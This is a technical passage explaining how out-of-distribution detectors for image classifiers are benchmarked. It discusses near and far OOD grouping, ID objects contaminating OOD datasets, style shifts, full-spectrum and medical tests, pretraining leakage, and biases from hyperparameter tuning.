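SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 classes of ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that also contains the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes. NINCO has 5,879 hand-checked images. Textures contains images of patterned surfaces, iNaturalist images of plants, and OpenImage-O varied web photographs.

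Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 TinyImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images that overlapped with CIFAR classes, and set some OOD images aside for validation. They excluded the resized versions of TinyImageNet and LSUN that early papers used, because resizing left visible artifacts that made detection trivial. Every near-OOD group includes a dataset from the same source as the ID data. For example, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are subsets of one older collection, so their images differ little in style.

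The main results are AUROCs averaged over the datasets in each group. SSB-hard and NINCO therefore count equally, although SSB-hard has eight times as many images. Pooling the images would give SSB-hard 89% of the weight.

### What makes a dataset near or far

For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues grouped the OOD datasets by content, counting photographs of objects as near-OOD and digits, textures and scenes as far-OOD. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied for this, so they grouped its OOD datasets by how well existing detectors did on them.

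This makes the ImageNet grouping circular. The near-OOD datasets are guaranteed to be harder for the detectors used in the sorting, so that difference isn't a discovery. The grouping may also favour new methods, because datasets count as "near" when older methods did badly on them. A new method with different weaknesses has an advantage in the near-OOD average, even if it does worse on datasets where the older methods did well.

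The "near" and "far" groups can also go out of date. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors with EVA02-L, a large pretrained image classifier. The lowest FPR95 from any detector was 21.2% on Textures, a "far" dataset, and 16.9% on NINCO, a "near" one.

Grouping datasets by content avoids the circularity, but the groups may not match difficulty. In the CIFAR-100 results of Zhang and colleagues, MSP has an AUROC of 80.3% on near-OOD data and only 77.8% on far-OOD data, which is supposed to be easier to detect.

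A third option is to measure distance. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* does this with features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. It computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of each dataset's features and then the Fréchet distance between the two datasets:

$$\text{FD}^2 = \lVert \mu_{\text{ID}}-\mu_{\text{OOD}}\rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\Big(\Sigma_{\text{ID}}+\Sigma_{\text{OOD}}-2\big(\Sigma_{\text{ID}}^{1/2}\,\Sigma_{\text{OOD}}\,\Sigma_{\text{ID}}^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big)$$

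The distance doesn't depend on the scores under comparison, and the same OOD dataset can be near one ID dataset and far from another. However, the distance depends on what CLIP's features capture, and a single number for a whole dataset doesn't show whether the dataset mixes easy and hard images.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) divides images into subsets by how much their meaning and appearance differ from the ID data. Most methods performed much better as the difference in meaning grew, though GradNorm, the gradient-based score, depended less on this difference. Some methods also treated images with large changes in appearance as OOD.

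### ID objects in OOD datasets

An image from an OOD dataset may show one of the classifier's classes. For *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected 400 random images from each of eleven OOD datasets for ImageNet classifiers. They counted an image as ID if any of the thousand classes was visible, even in the background.

They found two kinds of contamination. In categorical contamination, the OOD class itself overlaps with an ID class, as with "hayfield" in the Places dataset and "hay" in ImageNet. In incidental contamination, the OOD class is legitimate but the image also contains an ID object, such as a plane in a photograph labelled "sky".

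The effect on AUROC is simple to work out. Let $c$ be the contaminated share of the OOD dataset. Let $A$ be the probability that an ID test image outscores a genuine OOD image, and $B$ the probability that it outscores a contaminated one. Then

$$\text{measured AUROC} = (1-c)\,A + c\,B$$

If contaminated images score like any other ID images, $B$ is 0.5. Then even a perfect detector, with $A=1$, can't reach an AUROC above $1-c/2$. The table compares this ceiling with the best AUROCs that Rozumnyi and colleagues measured with EVA02-L.

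| OOD dataset | Images with an ID object | Ceiling if $B=0.5$ | Best measured AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Places | 59.5% | 70.3% | 94.6% |
| Species | 57.0% | 71.5% | 88.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 79.2% | 92.7% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 87.2% | 94.1% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 97.6% | 98.8% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 98.8% | 99.8% |

Every measured AUROC is above the ceiling, so $B$ must be higher than 0.5. For Places, even if $A$ were 1, $B$ would have to be about 0.91. The detector therefore gives most contaminated images lower scores than ordinary ID images, perhaps because the ID object is small or partly hidden. Rejecting these images raises the AUROC even though they contain known objects, so the contamination doesn't produce an obviously poor result.

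Contamination can reverse a ranking. Suppose detector X has $A=0.95$ and $B=0.5$, while detector Y has $A=0.90$ and $B=0.75$. X is better at finding genuine outliers and correctly treats contaminated images as ID. On a clean dataset, X leads 95% to 90%. At SSB-hard's contamination rate of 41.6%, Y leads 84% to 76%. They tie when one image in six is contaminated.

Bitterwolf and colleagues show how this happens with real classifiers. One photograph of a flying fox has oranges, an ImageNet class, in the background. A strong vision transformer (ViT) recognised the oranges with high confidence, while a weaker ResNet-50 mistook the animal for a squirrel monkey with low confidence. The benchmark counted the ViT's answer as a false acceptance and the ResNet-50's as a correct rejection.

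Removing the contaminated images from the Species sample lowered the transformer's FPR95 by 25.6 points with MSP and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis score. On Places, the reductions were 19.6 and 26.3 points. Contamination had therefore made the Mahalanobis score's advantage over MSP look smaller than it was.

OpenOOD v1.5 still uses all 49,000 SSB-hard images, and they account for half of its near-OOD average on ImageNet. If a method leads on that average, readers should check that it also leads on NINCO alone. Contamination also complicates the comparison above, in which Textures was harder than NINCO, because many of the accepted Textures images may show ID objects.

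### Checking the images by hand

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") by inspecting every image themselves. They displayed a classifier's five most likely classes beside each image to help them remember the thousand ID classes. They dropped ambiguous images and read class names strictly. For example, they rejected photographs of the Sumatran orangutan because one name for the ImageNet class is "orangutan", even though another name for the same class refers only to the Bornean species.

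NINCO's 64 classes also let researchers see where a detector fails. The best combination that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested, a ViT with the Mahalanobis score, accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seal images, 91% of cat-faced spider images and 84% of donut images as in-distribution at the usual threshold. They therefore recommend publishing the distribution of results over classes as well as the mean. In their tests, the maximum logit had a better mean than MSP mainly because it did better on the easy classes, while the two scores performed similarly on the hard ones.

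Bitterwolf and colleagues also supply 17 "unit tests", each with 400 synthetic images such as plain black, stripes or noise. These images should be easy to reject, and a detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of them. Yet the Mahalanobis score and ViM each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. With one ConvNeXt network, both accepted every all-black image, which a camera would produce with its lens cap on. Averaging these tests into the main result would hide such failures, so they report the number of failed tests separately.

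The ID test set needs checking too. Rozumnyi and colleagues examined 2,597 ImageNet validation images that an earlier relabelling project could not assign to any class. They confirmed that 655 show something outside the thousand classes, returned 962 to the ID data and set 980 aside as unclear. The 655 images are only 1.3% of the validation set, but FPR95 uses a threshold that rejects just 5% of the images labelled ID. If a perfect detector were tested on this set, about a quarter of those rejected images would really be OOD.

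These 655 images are a very hard OOD test set. The best of the eight ordinary classifiers had an FPR95 of 64.4%, with sampling error of less than 4 points either way. The images are hard partly because of how they were selected, since ImageNet's human checkers had already judged that each one showed an ID class. They test a detector on the most confusing outliers, so the results tell us little about how it handles typical ones.

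A different leak affects detectors that fit a model to ID features. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a class labelled OOD was left in the data used to fit the detector. The detector had learned the class as normal, which inverted its scores. Checking only the test images would miss this problem.

### Separating new classes from new styles

Even a dataset free of ID objects can differ from the ID data in style, and then a high AUROC may partly reflect the style. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, built a dataset to reduce this problem. They took candidate classes from ImageNet-21K, whose makers collected images in the same way as for ImageNet-1K. They then removed several groups of classes:

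- ImageNet-1K classes and anything broader or narrower, such as "frozen dessert", which includes the ID class "ice cream"
- all living things, because the category tree handles them inconsistently ("herbivore" isn't listed as a parent of "cattle")
- classes that a coarser reading of the ID classes would include, as a dog-or-vehicle classifier might treat a cat as another animal
- classes that people can't reliably tell apart in photographs, such as "viola" and the ID class "violin".

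After 26 hours of manual selection and review, 31,807 images in 637 classes remained. The table gives AUROCs averaged over 13 networks. The ID images in the last column come from ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet classes in other styles.

| Score | ImageNet against OpenImage-O | ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R against ImageNet-OOD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% |
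| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 38.9% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 46.2% |

ASH-B, which alters the network's features before computing a score, beats MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but loses slightly on ImageNet-OOD. In the last column, every AUROC is below 50%, which means the scores tend to rank restyled pictures of known classes as more likely to be out-of-distribution than ordinary photographs of unknown classes. This tendency is weakest for MSP.

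The first two columns alone don't prove that style caused the lost advantage, because the two OOD datasets also contain different classes. Yang and colleagues strengthened the case for style with a second experiment, in which they split ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into subsets at similar distances from ImageNet, measured with an independent network's features. At similar distances, energy, ViM and ReAct still flagged the restyled images more readily than the new classes.

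Running the scores on an untrained network with random weights is a quick way to check whether an OOD dataset differs from the ID data in low-level appearance. Such a network has learned no classes, so the AUROC should be about 50%. In tests with untrained networks, it was about 50% on ImageNet-OOD, but the scores reliably flagged blurred images as OOD and ranked noisy images as more in-distribution than clean ones.

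Leaving out all living things also leaves out the many hard cases that involve animals and plants. NINCO keeps them but draws on more sources. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) instead splits ImageNet itself between closely related classes, for example with "dalmatian" as ID and "Great Pyrenees" as OOD. This keeps the source the same but requires a classifier restricted to the ID classes.

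### Full-spectrum testing

A user may want a score to accept a blurred photo of a dog, a known class, and reject a photo of a car, an unknown one. Full-spectrum testing checks for this by adding altered or newly collected images of known classes to the ID test data. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues add 10,000 images with corruptions such as noise and blur, the restyled images of ImageNet-R, and ImageNet-V2, a newly collected version of the test set. They leave the OOD datasets unchanged.

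The near-OOD AUROC of most methods fell by more than 10 points. Here are three of them on a ResNet-50, including SHE, which compares an image's features with those of the training data:

| Score | Near-OOD, standard | Near-OOD, full-spectrum | Far-OOD, standard | Far-OOD, full-spectrum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 76.0% | 60.8% | 85.2% | 72.3% |
| GradNorm | 73.0% | 62.7% | 90.3% | 83.5% |
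| SHE | 73.8% | 61.2% | 90.9% | 83.0% |

MSP goes from first to last of the three on near-OOD data. But the classifier's accuracy also falls, from 76.2% on the ordinary ID images to 54.4% on the full-spectrum ones. Nearly half the images that a score should accept in this test therefore have wrong predictions, and MSP is penalized for giving them low confidence. When Yang and colleagues instead counted misclassified ImageNet-R images as inputs to reject, MSP's AUROC in the last column of the previous table rose from 48.0% to 76.1%, the highest of all nine scores. Energy reached 66.4%.

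A full-spectrum AUROC also depends on the mix of ID images, because it is an average over the kinds of ID image, weighted by their proportions. Yang and colleagues report MSP AUROCs of 79.8% for ordinary images and 48.0% for restyled ones. The combined AUROC would be 73.4% if a fifth of the ID images were restyled and 63.9% if half were.

Training the classifier on randomly altered images can reduce the drop. One such method, AugMix, raised SHE's full-spectrum near-OOD AUROC from 61.2% to 69.7%. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) found that a version of ASH had the best full-spectrum performance among methods that modify features before scoring.

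Researchers disagree on whether altered images should count as ID. Zhang and colleagues count them as ID because a person wouldn't call them unknown. Gutbrod and colleagues reply that in medicine, where training data are scarce, detecting a new scanner may be as important as detecting a new disease. Both aims are reasonable, so it is better to report three comparisons separately: ordinary ID images against new classes, altered ID images against new classes, and ordinary against altered ID images. Readers can then combine them to suit either aim.

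### What an average over datasets hides

Early papers often introduced a method by showing that it beat its predecessors on a few pairs of ID and OOD datasets. In 2021, Tajwar and colleagues tested this practice by comparing methods on 16 pairs of small-image datasets, such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with the same training procedure. No method was best on every pair. The Mahalanobis score beat ODIN on 12 of the 16 pairs, but on only 3 when they trained on a tenth of the ID data. They attribute the change to the difficulty of estimating a covariance matrix from few examples.

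Two artificial datasets show why we shouldn't expect any method to do best on every dataset. In the first, the outliers are far from both the training points and the boundary between the classes. The classifier is very confident about them, so MSP has an AUROC of 0%, while the distance to the nearest training point has an AUROC of 100%. In the second, the outliers are close to the boundary, with a few stray ID points near them. MSP then gets 100% and the distance score gets 32.5%.

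OpenOOD v1.5 found the same inconsistency with many more methods. The last column of this table is a plain average of the other four.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% | 86.2% |
| ViM | 88.7% | 93.5% | 72.1% | 92.7% | 86.7% |
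| ReAct | 87.1% | 90.4% | 77.4% | 93.7% | 87.1% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% | 81.9% |

ReAct has the best average without being best in any column. ASH has the worst average but is the best of the five on both ImageNet groups, so a user with an ImageNet classifier would be wrong to discard it because of its CIFAR-10 results. An average is useful only if its mix of datasets roughly matches the user's inputs. Otherwise, per-dataset results and a count of wins and losses against a baseline such as MSP are more informative.

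### Do rankings carry over to medical images?

OpenMIBOOD, the medical benchmark by Gutbrod and colleagues, tests 24 post-hoc methods on 14 datasets in three groups, each with its own classifier. The first classifier recognises dividing cells in tissue slides, the second surgical instruments in video frames, and the third signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The table compares the methods' near-OOD AUROCs on OpenMIBOOD with those from OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K test.

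| Score | Tissue slides | Surgical instruments | Brain scans | ImageNet-1K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mahalanobis, many layers | 91.8% | 97.1% | 99.5% | 49.7% |
| ViM | 62.7% | 81.1% | 98.4% | 72.1% |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 63.2% | 76.5% | 96.2% | 55.4% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 61.6% | 55.4% | 97.7% | 71.1% |
| ASH | 56.0% | 40.2% | 76.5% | 78.2% |
| MSP | 55.9% | 50.2% | 53.5% | 76.0% |
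| Energy | 56.9% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 75.9% |

The ranking of scores on the medical tests is nearly the reverse of the ranking on ImageNet. The many-layer Mahalanobis score is no better than chance on ImageNet but comes first on all three medical tests, where logit scores are often at or below chance. This can happen when a classifier is more confident on OOD frames than on ID frames. For example, the instrument classifier gave its "grasper" predictions an average probability of 79% on ID frames and 94% on frames from a different kind of surgery, with robotic instruments that were not in its training data.

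The winning method had an advantage, though, because its layer weights were fitted to held-out images from the same near-OOD datasets. It is also very sensitive to changes of equipment. On tissue slides, it separated the ID images from images of the same cell types taken with other scanners with an AUROC of 99.2%, higher than its result for near-OOD data. Its performance dropped sharply on a new cell type from the same scanner and institution as the ID data, but was almost perfect when the species, scanner and institution changed as well.

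So the medical results partly measure how well each score detects images from another hospital. Gutbrod and colleagues also suggest that medical images vary less and fall into fewer classes, which may make features more compact and help distance scores. The benchmark can't separate these explanations, but it does show that using an ImageNet leaderboard to choose a score for medical images is risky.

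Separating altered ID data from near-OOD data can take judgement. CT scans of the same patients have the same diagnoses as the MRI scans used in training, so they are ID by class. Gutbrod and colleagues still treat them as near-OOD, because a classifier trained on MRI can't be expected to classify them reliably.

### When the network has already seen the "unknown" classes

Many current classifiers start from a backbone, a large network that someone else has trained on a huge image collection. Examples include CLIP and DINOv2, the latter trained without labels. The training images for either may include many examples of the OOD test classes. For such a classifier, "OOD" can mean only that a class isn't on the user's list, not that the backbone was trained without images of it.

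Pretraining often improves OOD detection. Zhang and colleagues compared three classifiers with the same architecture on ImageNet. The one with DINOv2 features beat the ordinary one in every OOD test. CLIP, which classified images by comparing them with class names and had no further training, did much better than the ordinary one on far-OOD data but had no consistent advantage on near-OOD data. *COOkeD* (2025) reports a similar pattern, with an important exception. On texture images from a domain unfamiliar to CLIP, CLIP was very poor at near-OOD detection, and a small ResNet-18 trained on images from that domain did much better.

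Evidence that the gains from pretraining come from familiarity with the test classes is so far weak. Roughly 50 of NINCO's 64 classes correspond to a class in ImageNet-21K, a common pretraining dataset, according to a list by Bitterwolf and colleagues. They checked whether pretraining on ImageNet-21K helped more with those classes than with the rest and found no substantial difference. Familiarity also doesn't guarantee detection. A ViT trained to name ImageNet-21K classes correctly identified 92% of the Galápagos fur seals, but the pretrained ViT with ImageNet-1K classes and the Mahalanobis score accepted 98% of them as ID.

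Rozumnyi and colleagues found a more direct sign that a network can know a class and still not flag it. They tested networks like CLIP with a score that compares each image with the ID class names $t_c$ and a list of other names $\hat{t}_m$:

$$g(x) = \frac{\sum_c a(x,t_c)}{\sum_c a(x,t_c) + \sum_m a(x,\hat{t}_m)}$$

Here $a$ grows with the similarity between an image and a name, so an image that fits one of the other names better gets a low score. SigLIP2 is one of the strongest such networks. The table shows how its FPR95 depended on that list in the test with the 655 outliers from ImageNet's validation set.

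| Other names in the score | FPR95 |
| --- | --- |
| None (best score from ID names only) | 71.8% |
| 5,000 words from a general dictionary | 68.9% |
| About 19,600 close relatives of the ID classes, written by a language model | 51.3% |
| The true names of the outliers | 6.0% |

The last row isn't a usable detector, since it needs the outliers' class names in advance, but it shows that SigLIP2 could tell nearly all the outliers apart once it had those names. Access to the names is therefore a new kind of leak. The dictionary in the second row is WordNet, which also supplies the class names of ImageNet-21K, so a detector using it may have the exact names of test classes in SSB-hard or ImageNet-OOD. Evaluators should search such lists for the OOD class names and report results with and without the matches.

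Researchers testing pretrained image backbones can name the pretraining data and, where its classes are known, report results separately for OOD classes that appear in it and those that don't. *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* (2023) trains a simple classifier on top of a pretrained network, then tests it on OOD images like those used in pretraining. In its tests with CLIP, the k-nearest-neighbour score did better than MSP. When the pretraining data is a web-scale collection that nobody can search fully, researchers can instead test on images unlikely to be on the web, such as the 3.1 million from a specialised industrial setting in *ICONIC-444* (2026).

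## Tuning hyperparameters on validation data

Many of the scores compared so far have hyperparameters that affect their results. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) computed the Mahalanobis score from each layer of a network, on skin images with ink marks as the anomaly. It found that conclusions about a method can be highly sensitive to choices such as the layer. If researchers pick the layer by looking at the test results, those results no longer show how well the method would do on new data.

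A sound comparison takes every method through the same steps:

1. List every free choice. ODIN has two, the temperature $T$ and the size $\varepsilon$ of the nudge to the pixels. The full Mahalanobis method has $\varepsilon$ and a weight for each layer. Some choices are easy to overlook, such as which checkpoint of the classifier to keep after training.
2. Split the data into a validation set and a test set.
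3. Write down the values to try (the grid) and the metric to optimize.
4. Compute the metric on the validation set for every setting in the grid, and keep the best setting.
5. Freeze that setting and run the test once.

The split between validation and test data should keep related images together. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, tuned scores on clean ImageNet images and also tested them on corrupted copies, leaving out copies of the images used for tuning.

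Step 3 should use the metric that the comparison will report. For example, if detectors A and B from the section on AUROC were two settings of one method, tuning for AUROC would select A, but tuning for FPR95 would select B.

Step 5 is the easiest to violate without noticing. If a researcher changes the method after a disappointing test result and then tests again, they have tuned on the test data, even without a formal grid search.

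### Tuning for misclassification detection

Misclassification detection needs only ID data for tuning, because the examples to reject are the classifier's own mistakes. But the tuning images must be ones the classifier was not trained on. Suppose a network correctly classifies 99.9% of its 50,000 training images and 95% of new images. It makes only 50 errors on the training set, and many of those will be on mislabelled or very odd images that it still got wrong after many passes. A setting that detects those errors may be poor at detecting the more ordinary errors the network makes on new images. Nearest-neighbour feature scores are also misleading on training images, because each image is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero.

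Cattelan and Silva took 5,000 images from ImageNet's validation set for tuning and tested on the other 45,000, with 84 pretrained classifiers and ten random splits. One of their scores centres the logits, divides them by their $p$-norm and takes the largest:

$$g(x) = \max_k \frac{f_k(x)-\bar f(x)}{\lVert f(x)-\bar f(x)\rVert_p}, \qquad \lVert v\rVert_p = \Big(\sum_k |v_k|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

Here $\bar f(x)$ is the mean of the logits. A larger $p$ makes the norm depend more on the largest logits. The grid for $p$ contained the whole numbers from 0 to 10. For scores that use a softmax, the search also covered temperatures from 0.01 to 3 in steps of 0.01.

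Tuning for AURC, the metric used for the results, made a large difference. The usual way to set a softmax temperature is to maximize the likelihood of the correct labels, which is meant to produce accurate probabilities. The table shows normalised AURC, where lower is better, for two of the classifiers.

| Score and tuning | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MSP, no tuning | 0.440 | 0.184 |
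| MSP, temperature tuned for likelihood | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| MSP, temperature tuned for AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Maximum logit with $p$-norm, tuned for AURC | 0.169 | 0.202 |

On EfficientNet, changing only the tuning metric lowered the result from 0.351 to 0.196. On VGG16, nothing beat plain MSP, and the $p$-norm score was worse. Cattelan and Silva therefore add MSP to the grid as a fallback for when the new score doesn't beat it on the tuning data.

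### How many errors does tuning need?

The number of errors in the validation set usually matters more than the number of images. To compare two settings by AUROC_f, find the share of correct predictions that outscore each error under each setting. The average difference between these shares is the difference in AUROC_f. If the differences have a standard deviation of $s$, the errors needed to see a gap of $\delta$ at two standard errors are roughly

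$$n_{\text{errors}} = \left(\frac{2s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

With $s = 0.05$, detecting a gap of one point ($\delta = 0.01$) takes 100 errors, and detecting a gap of half a point takes 400. A classifier with 95% accuracy needs 2,000 validation images to produce 100 errors, while one with 80% accuracy needs 500. The formula leaves out the noise from the correct predictions, which is small when they greatly outnumber the errors. AURC may need more data because a few very confident errors can dominate it. If two settings are too close for the validation set to separate, choosing the worse one makes little difference.

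The rough figure of 100 errors agrees with Cattelan and Silva's results. Their $p$-norm score came close to its best performance on a ResNet-50 with fewer than 500 tuning images. That network misclassifies about 19% of ImageNet images, so 500 images contain about 95 errors.

Methods with more hyperparameters need more validation data. The next table shows the reduction in normalised AURC compared with MSP, averaged over all 84 classifiers, so higher is better.

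| Tuning images | MSP with temperature | Maximum logit with $p$-norm | MSP with $p$-norm and temperature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 0.058 | 0.069 | 0.068 |
| 1,000 | 0.056 | 0.068 | 0.064 |
| 500 | 0.052 | 0.067 | 0.058 |

The two $p$-norm scores are nearly equal with 5,000 tuning images. With 500, the one that also has a temperature to tune loses about a seventh of its gain. These averages slightly overstate every method's gain, because they count losses, and gains of 0.01 or less, as zero. This in effect assumes that the user always knows when to fall back to MSP, but a real user has to decide from the tuning images.

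### How OOD detectors came to have separate validation data

Tuning an OOD detector is harder because the outliers it will encounter are unknown. Early papers took validation images from the same datasets they used for testing. For ODIN, Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images from each OOD dataset and tried 210 settings, combining ten temperatures with 21 values of $\varepsilon$. For each dataset, they kept the setting with the lowest FPR95 on the held-out images and tested it on the rest, so the published results come from several differently tuned detectors. For one network trained on CIFAR-100, they used $T = 1000$ for photographs and $T = 1$ for random noise, while $\varepsilon$ ranged from 0.0018 to 0.0038.

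Lee and colleagues went further with the Mahalanobis score. They used 1,000 images from each pair of ID and OOD datasets to choose $\varepsilon$ and to fit the layer weights by logistic regression, labelling ID images positive and OOD images negative. The detector was therefore trained on examples from the same OOD dataset used to test it. When they tuned on adversarial images (ID images altered to fool the classifier) instead of OOD images, the AUROC of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on SVHN fell from 98.4% to 84.4%.

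In 2020, Hsu and colleagues tried to avoid this dependence with Generalized ODIN, described in the paper's subtitle as detection "without learning from out-of-distribution data". Other researchers have tuned on noise or altered ID images, but according to *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026), nobody had compared such substitutes systematically.

The ODIN and Mahalanobis papers both describe tuning hyperparameters on images separate from the test images. However, both sets of images came from the same OOD dataset, so the methods were tuned on the same kind of outlier they were tested on. Zhang and colleagues write that these two methods and Generalized ODIN all set hyperparameters on test samples, which is too strong a claim for ODIN and the Mahalanobis method.

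OpenOOD v1.5 deals with this by requiring that the validation OOD images share no classes with the test OOD images. The table gives its splits, with error counts estimated from the accuracy of the benchmark's classifiers.

| ID dataset | ID validation images | Expected errors among them | Validation OOD set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | about 50 | 1,000 TinyImageNet images from 20 held-out classes |
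| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | about 230 | the same 1,000 images |
| ImageNet-1K | 5,000 | about 1,190 | 1,763 images from OpenImage-O |

The ID validation images are held out from the original test data. The benchmark's software tries each setting on the validation data, then runs the final test with the one that has the highest AUROC. Zhang and colleagues also use the validation images to choose among training checkpoints. Newer work has adopted the same approach. For example, *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) holds out the same numbers of ID images and keeps the validation and test OOD classes disjoint.

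The CIFAR-10 validation set contains only about 50 errors, too few for careful tuning of misclassification detection. The OOD classes are new at test time, but some of the test images come from the same source as the validation images. Other TinyImageNet images make up half of the near-OOD average for both CIFAR datasets, and other OpenImage-O images make up a third of the far-OOD average for ImageNet. This can give some advantage to a setting that happens to suit the style of the validation source. Results on the remaining datasets are a stricter test, and the next section examines whether tuned settings carry over to them.

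### A grid search with eight settings

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) follows OpenOOD's protocol and tunes each detector on held-out ID and OOD images. Its grid for ODIN has four temperatures and two values of $\varepsilon$. Suppose we run that search for a CIFAR-10 classifier with 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD validation images. For each image, the search

- runs the network once to get the logits
- computes four gradients, one for each temperature, because the direction of the nudge depends on $T$
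- applies both nudge sizes for each temperature and runs the network on the eight altered images.

This takes 18,000 runs of the network and 8,000 gradient computations for all 2,000 images. Each setting then has 2,000 scores, from which we compute its AUROC. Here are some invented results:

| Temperature | $\varepsilon = 0.0014$ | $\varepsilon = 0.0028$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 86.9% | 85.8% |
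| 10 | 88.1% | 87.0% |
| 100 | 88.6% | 87.3% |
| 1000 | **88.7%** | 87.2% |

The search selects $T = 1000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0014$. Both values lie at the edge of the grid, which is usually a reason to extend it. Adding higher temperatures is probably unnecessary, because Liang and colleagues found that raising $T$ above 100 has little effect. But results improve as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, and 0.0014 is the smallest value in the grid, so smaller values may work better.

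Zero is the most important value missing from the grid for $\varepsilon$, because ODIN is the same as MSP only at $T = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0$. If MSP has an AUROC of 88.9% on these validation images, all eight settings are worse than the baseline, and the search cannot select it. The original 210 settings included MSP. In OpenOOD v1.5, ODIN had lower AUROCs than MSP on CIFAR-10, at 82.9% against 88.0% on near-OOD data and 88.0% against 90.7% on far-OOD data. The lack of zero in the grid may partly explain ODIN's lower AUROCs, although the networks and OOD datasets also differ from those in the original paper.

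After the grid search, we take the setting with the highest validation AUROC and compute its AUROC on the test images. We should expect the test AUROC to be slightly lower, because choosing the highest validation score favors settings that scored well partly by chance.

### What picking the best result adds

Suppose all eight settings are equally good, and someone tries them all on the test data and reports the best result. Each measured AUROC equals the true one plus a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest of the eight will usually have a positive error. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, it is on average $1.42\,\sigma$ above the true value.

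In practice, the errors are correlated because every setting scores the same images. If the test set happens to contain many easy images, all eight results go up together, and this has no effect on which one wins. Only the part of the error that differs between settings can produce a lucky winner. If each pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the expected bonus for $m$ settings is

$$\text{bonus} = \sigma\,\sqrt{1-\rho}\;\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z_1,\dots,Z_m)\big]$$

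where the $Z_i$ are independent standard normal variables. The table gives the bonus in units of $\sigma$ for some real grids, including the one for GEN, a score based on a form of entropy.

| Method and grid | Settings | Bonus, independent errors | Bonus, $\rho = 0.9$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ODIN, *One Model, Many Behaviors* | 8 | 1.4 | 0.45 |
| GEN, *One Model, Many Behaviors* | 42 | 2.2 | 0.69 |
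| ODIN, original paper | 210 | 2.8 | 0.87 |

For an AUROC near 89% measured on 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD images, $\sigma$ is roughly 0.8 points. Choosing the best of eight equally good settings would then give an apparent improvement of 1.1 points if their errors are independent, or 0.4 points if $\rho = 0.9$. For an FPR95 of 50% measured on only 124 misclassifications, the standard error was 4.5 points, so the apparent improvement would be 6.4 points with independent errors, or 2.0 points with $\rho = 0.9$. MSP gets no such improvement because it has nothing to tune, so a method that only equals MSP can appear to beat it.

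These figures are for equally good settings. If one setting is clearly better than the rest, luck rarely changes which one is chosen, and the bonus is close to zero. Neighbouring settings such as $T = 100$ and $T = 1000$ give almost the same scores, so a fine grid adds less to the bonus than the same number of unrelated settings would.

The best score on the validation set is partly due to luck, so it shouldn't be reported as the method's performance. Testing the chosen hyperparameters on other images removes this bias from the reported result.

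Choosing a separate setting for each OOD dataset gives a method another advantage, which remains when the method is tested on new images. Suppose one setting has AUROCs of 95% and 85% on two OOD datasets, and another has 85% and 95%. Both average 90%. A researcher who tunes separately for each dataset reports 95%, and this would hold up on new images from the same two datasets. But a user who doesn't know which outliers will arrive has to choose one setting and gets 90%. The early ODIN and Mahalanobis results have this advantage. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* also reports the best setting for each type of artefact, so its results show how well each method can do when the user knows what to look for.

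### Unequal effort

Even with separate validation data, a comparison is unfair if only one method is tuned on it. Researchers have a strong incentive to tune their own method carefully, and they can easily run the baselines with the values from the original papers, which may suit a different classifier. When Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN on cropped TinyImageNet images for three networks trained on CIFAR-10, the best perturbation size $\varepsilon$ was 0.0014 for a DenseNet but 0.0005 and 0.0004 for two Wide ResNets. Using the DenseNet value on either Wide ResNet would make the perturbation about three times too large.

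*One Model, Many Behaviors* retunes its detectors instead of using their default settings. These defaults usually come from a classifier with ordinary training, and using them on classifiers trained in other ways can bias the comparison.

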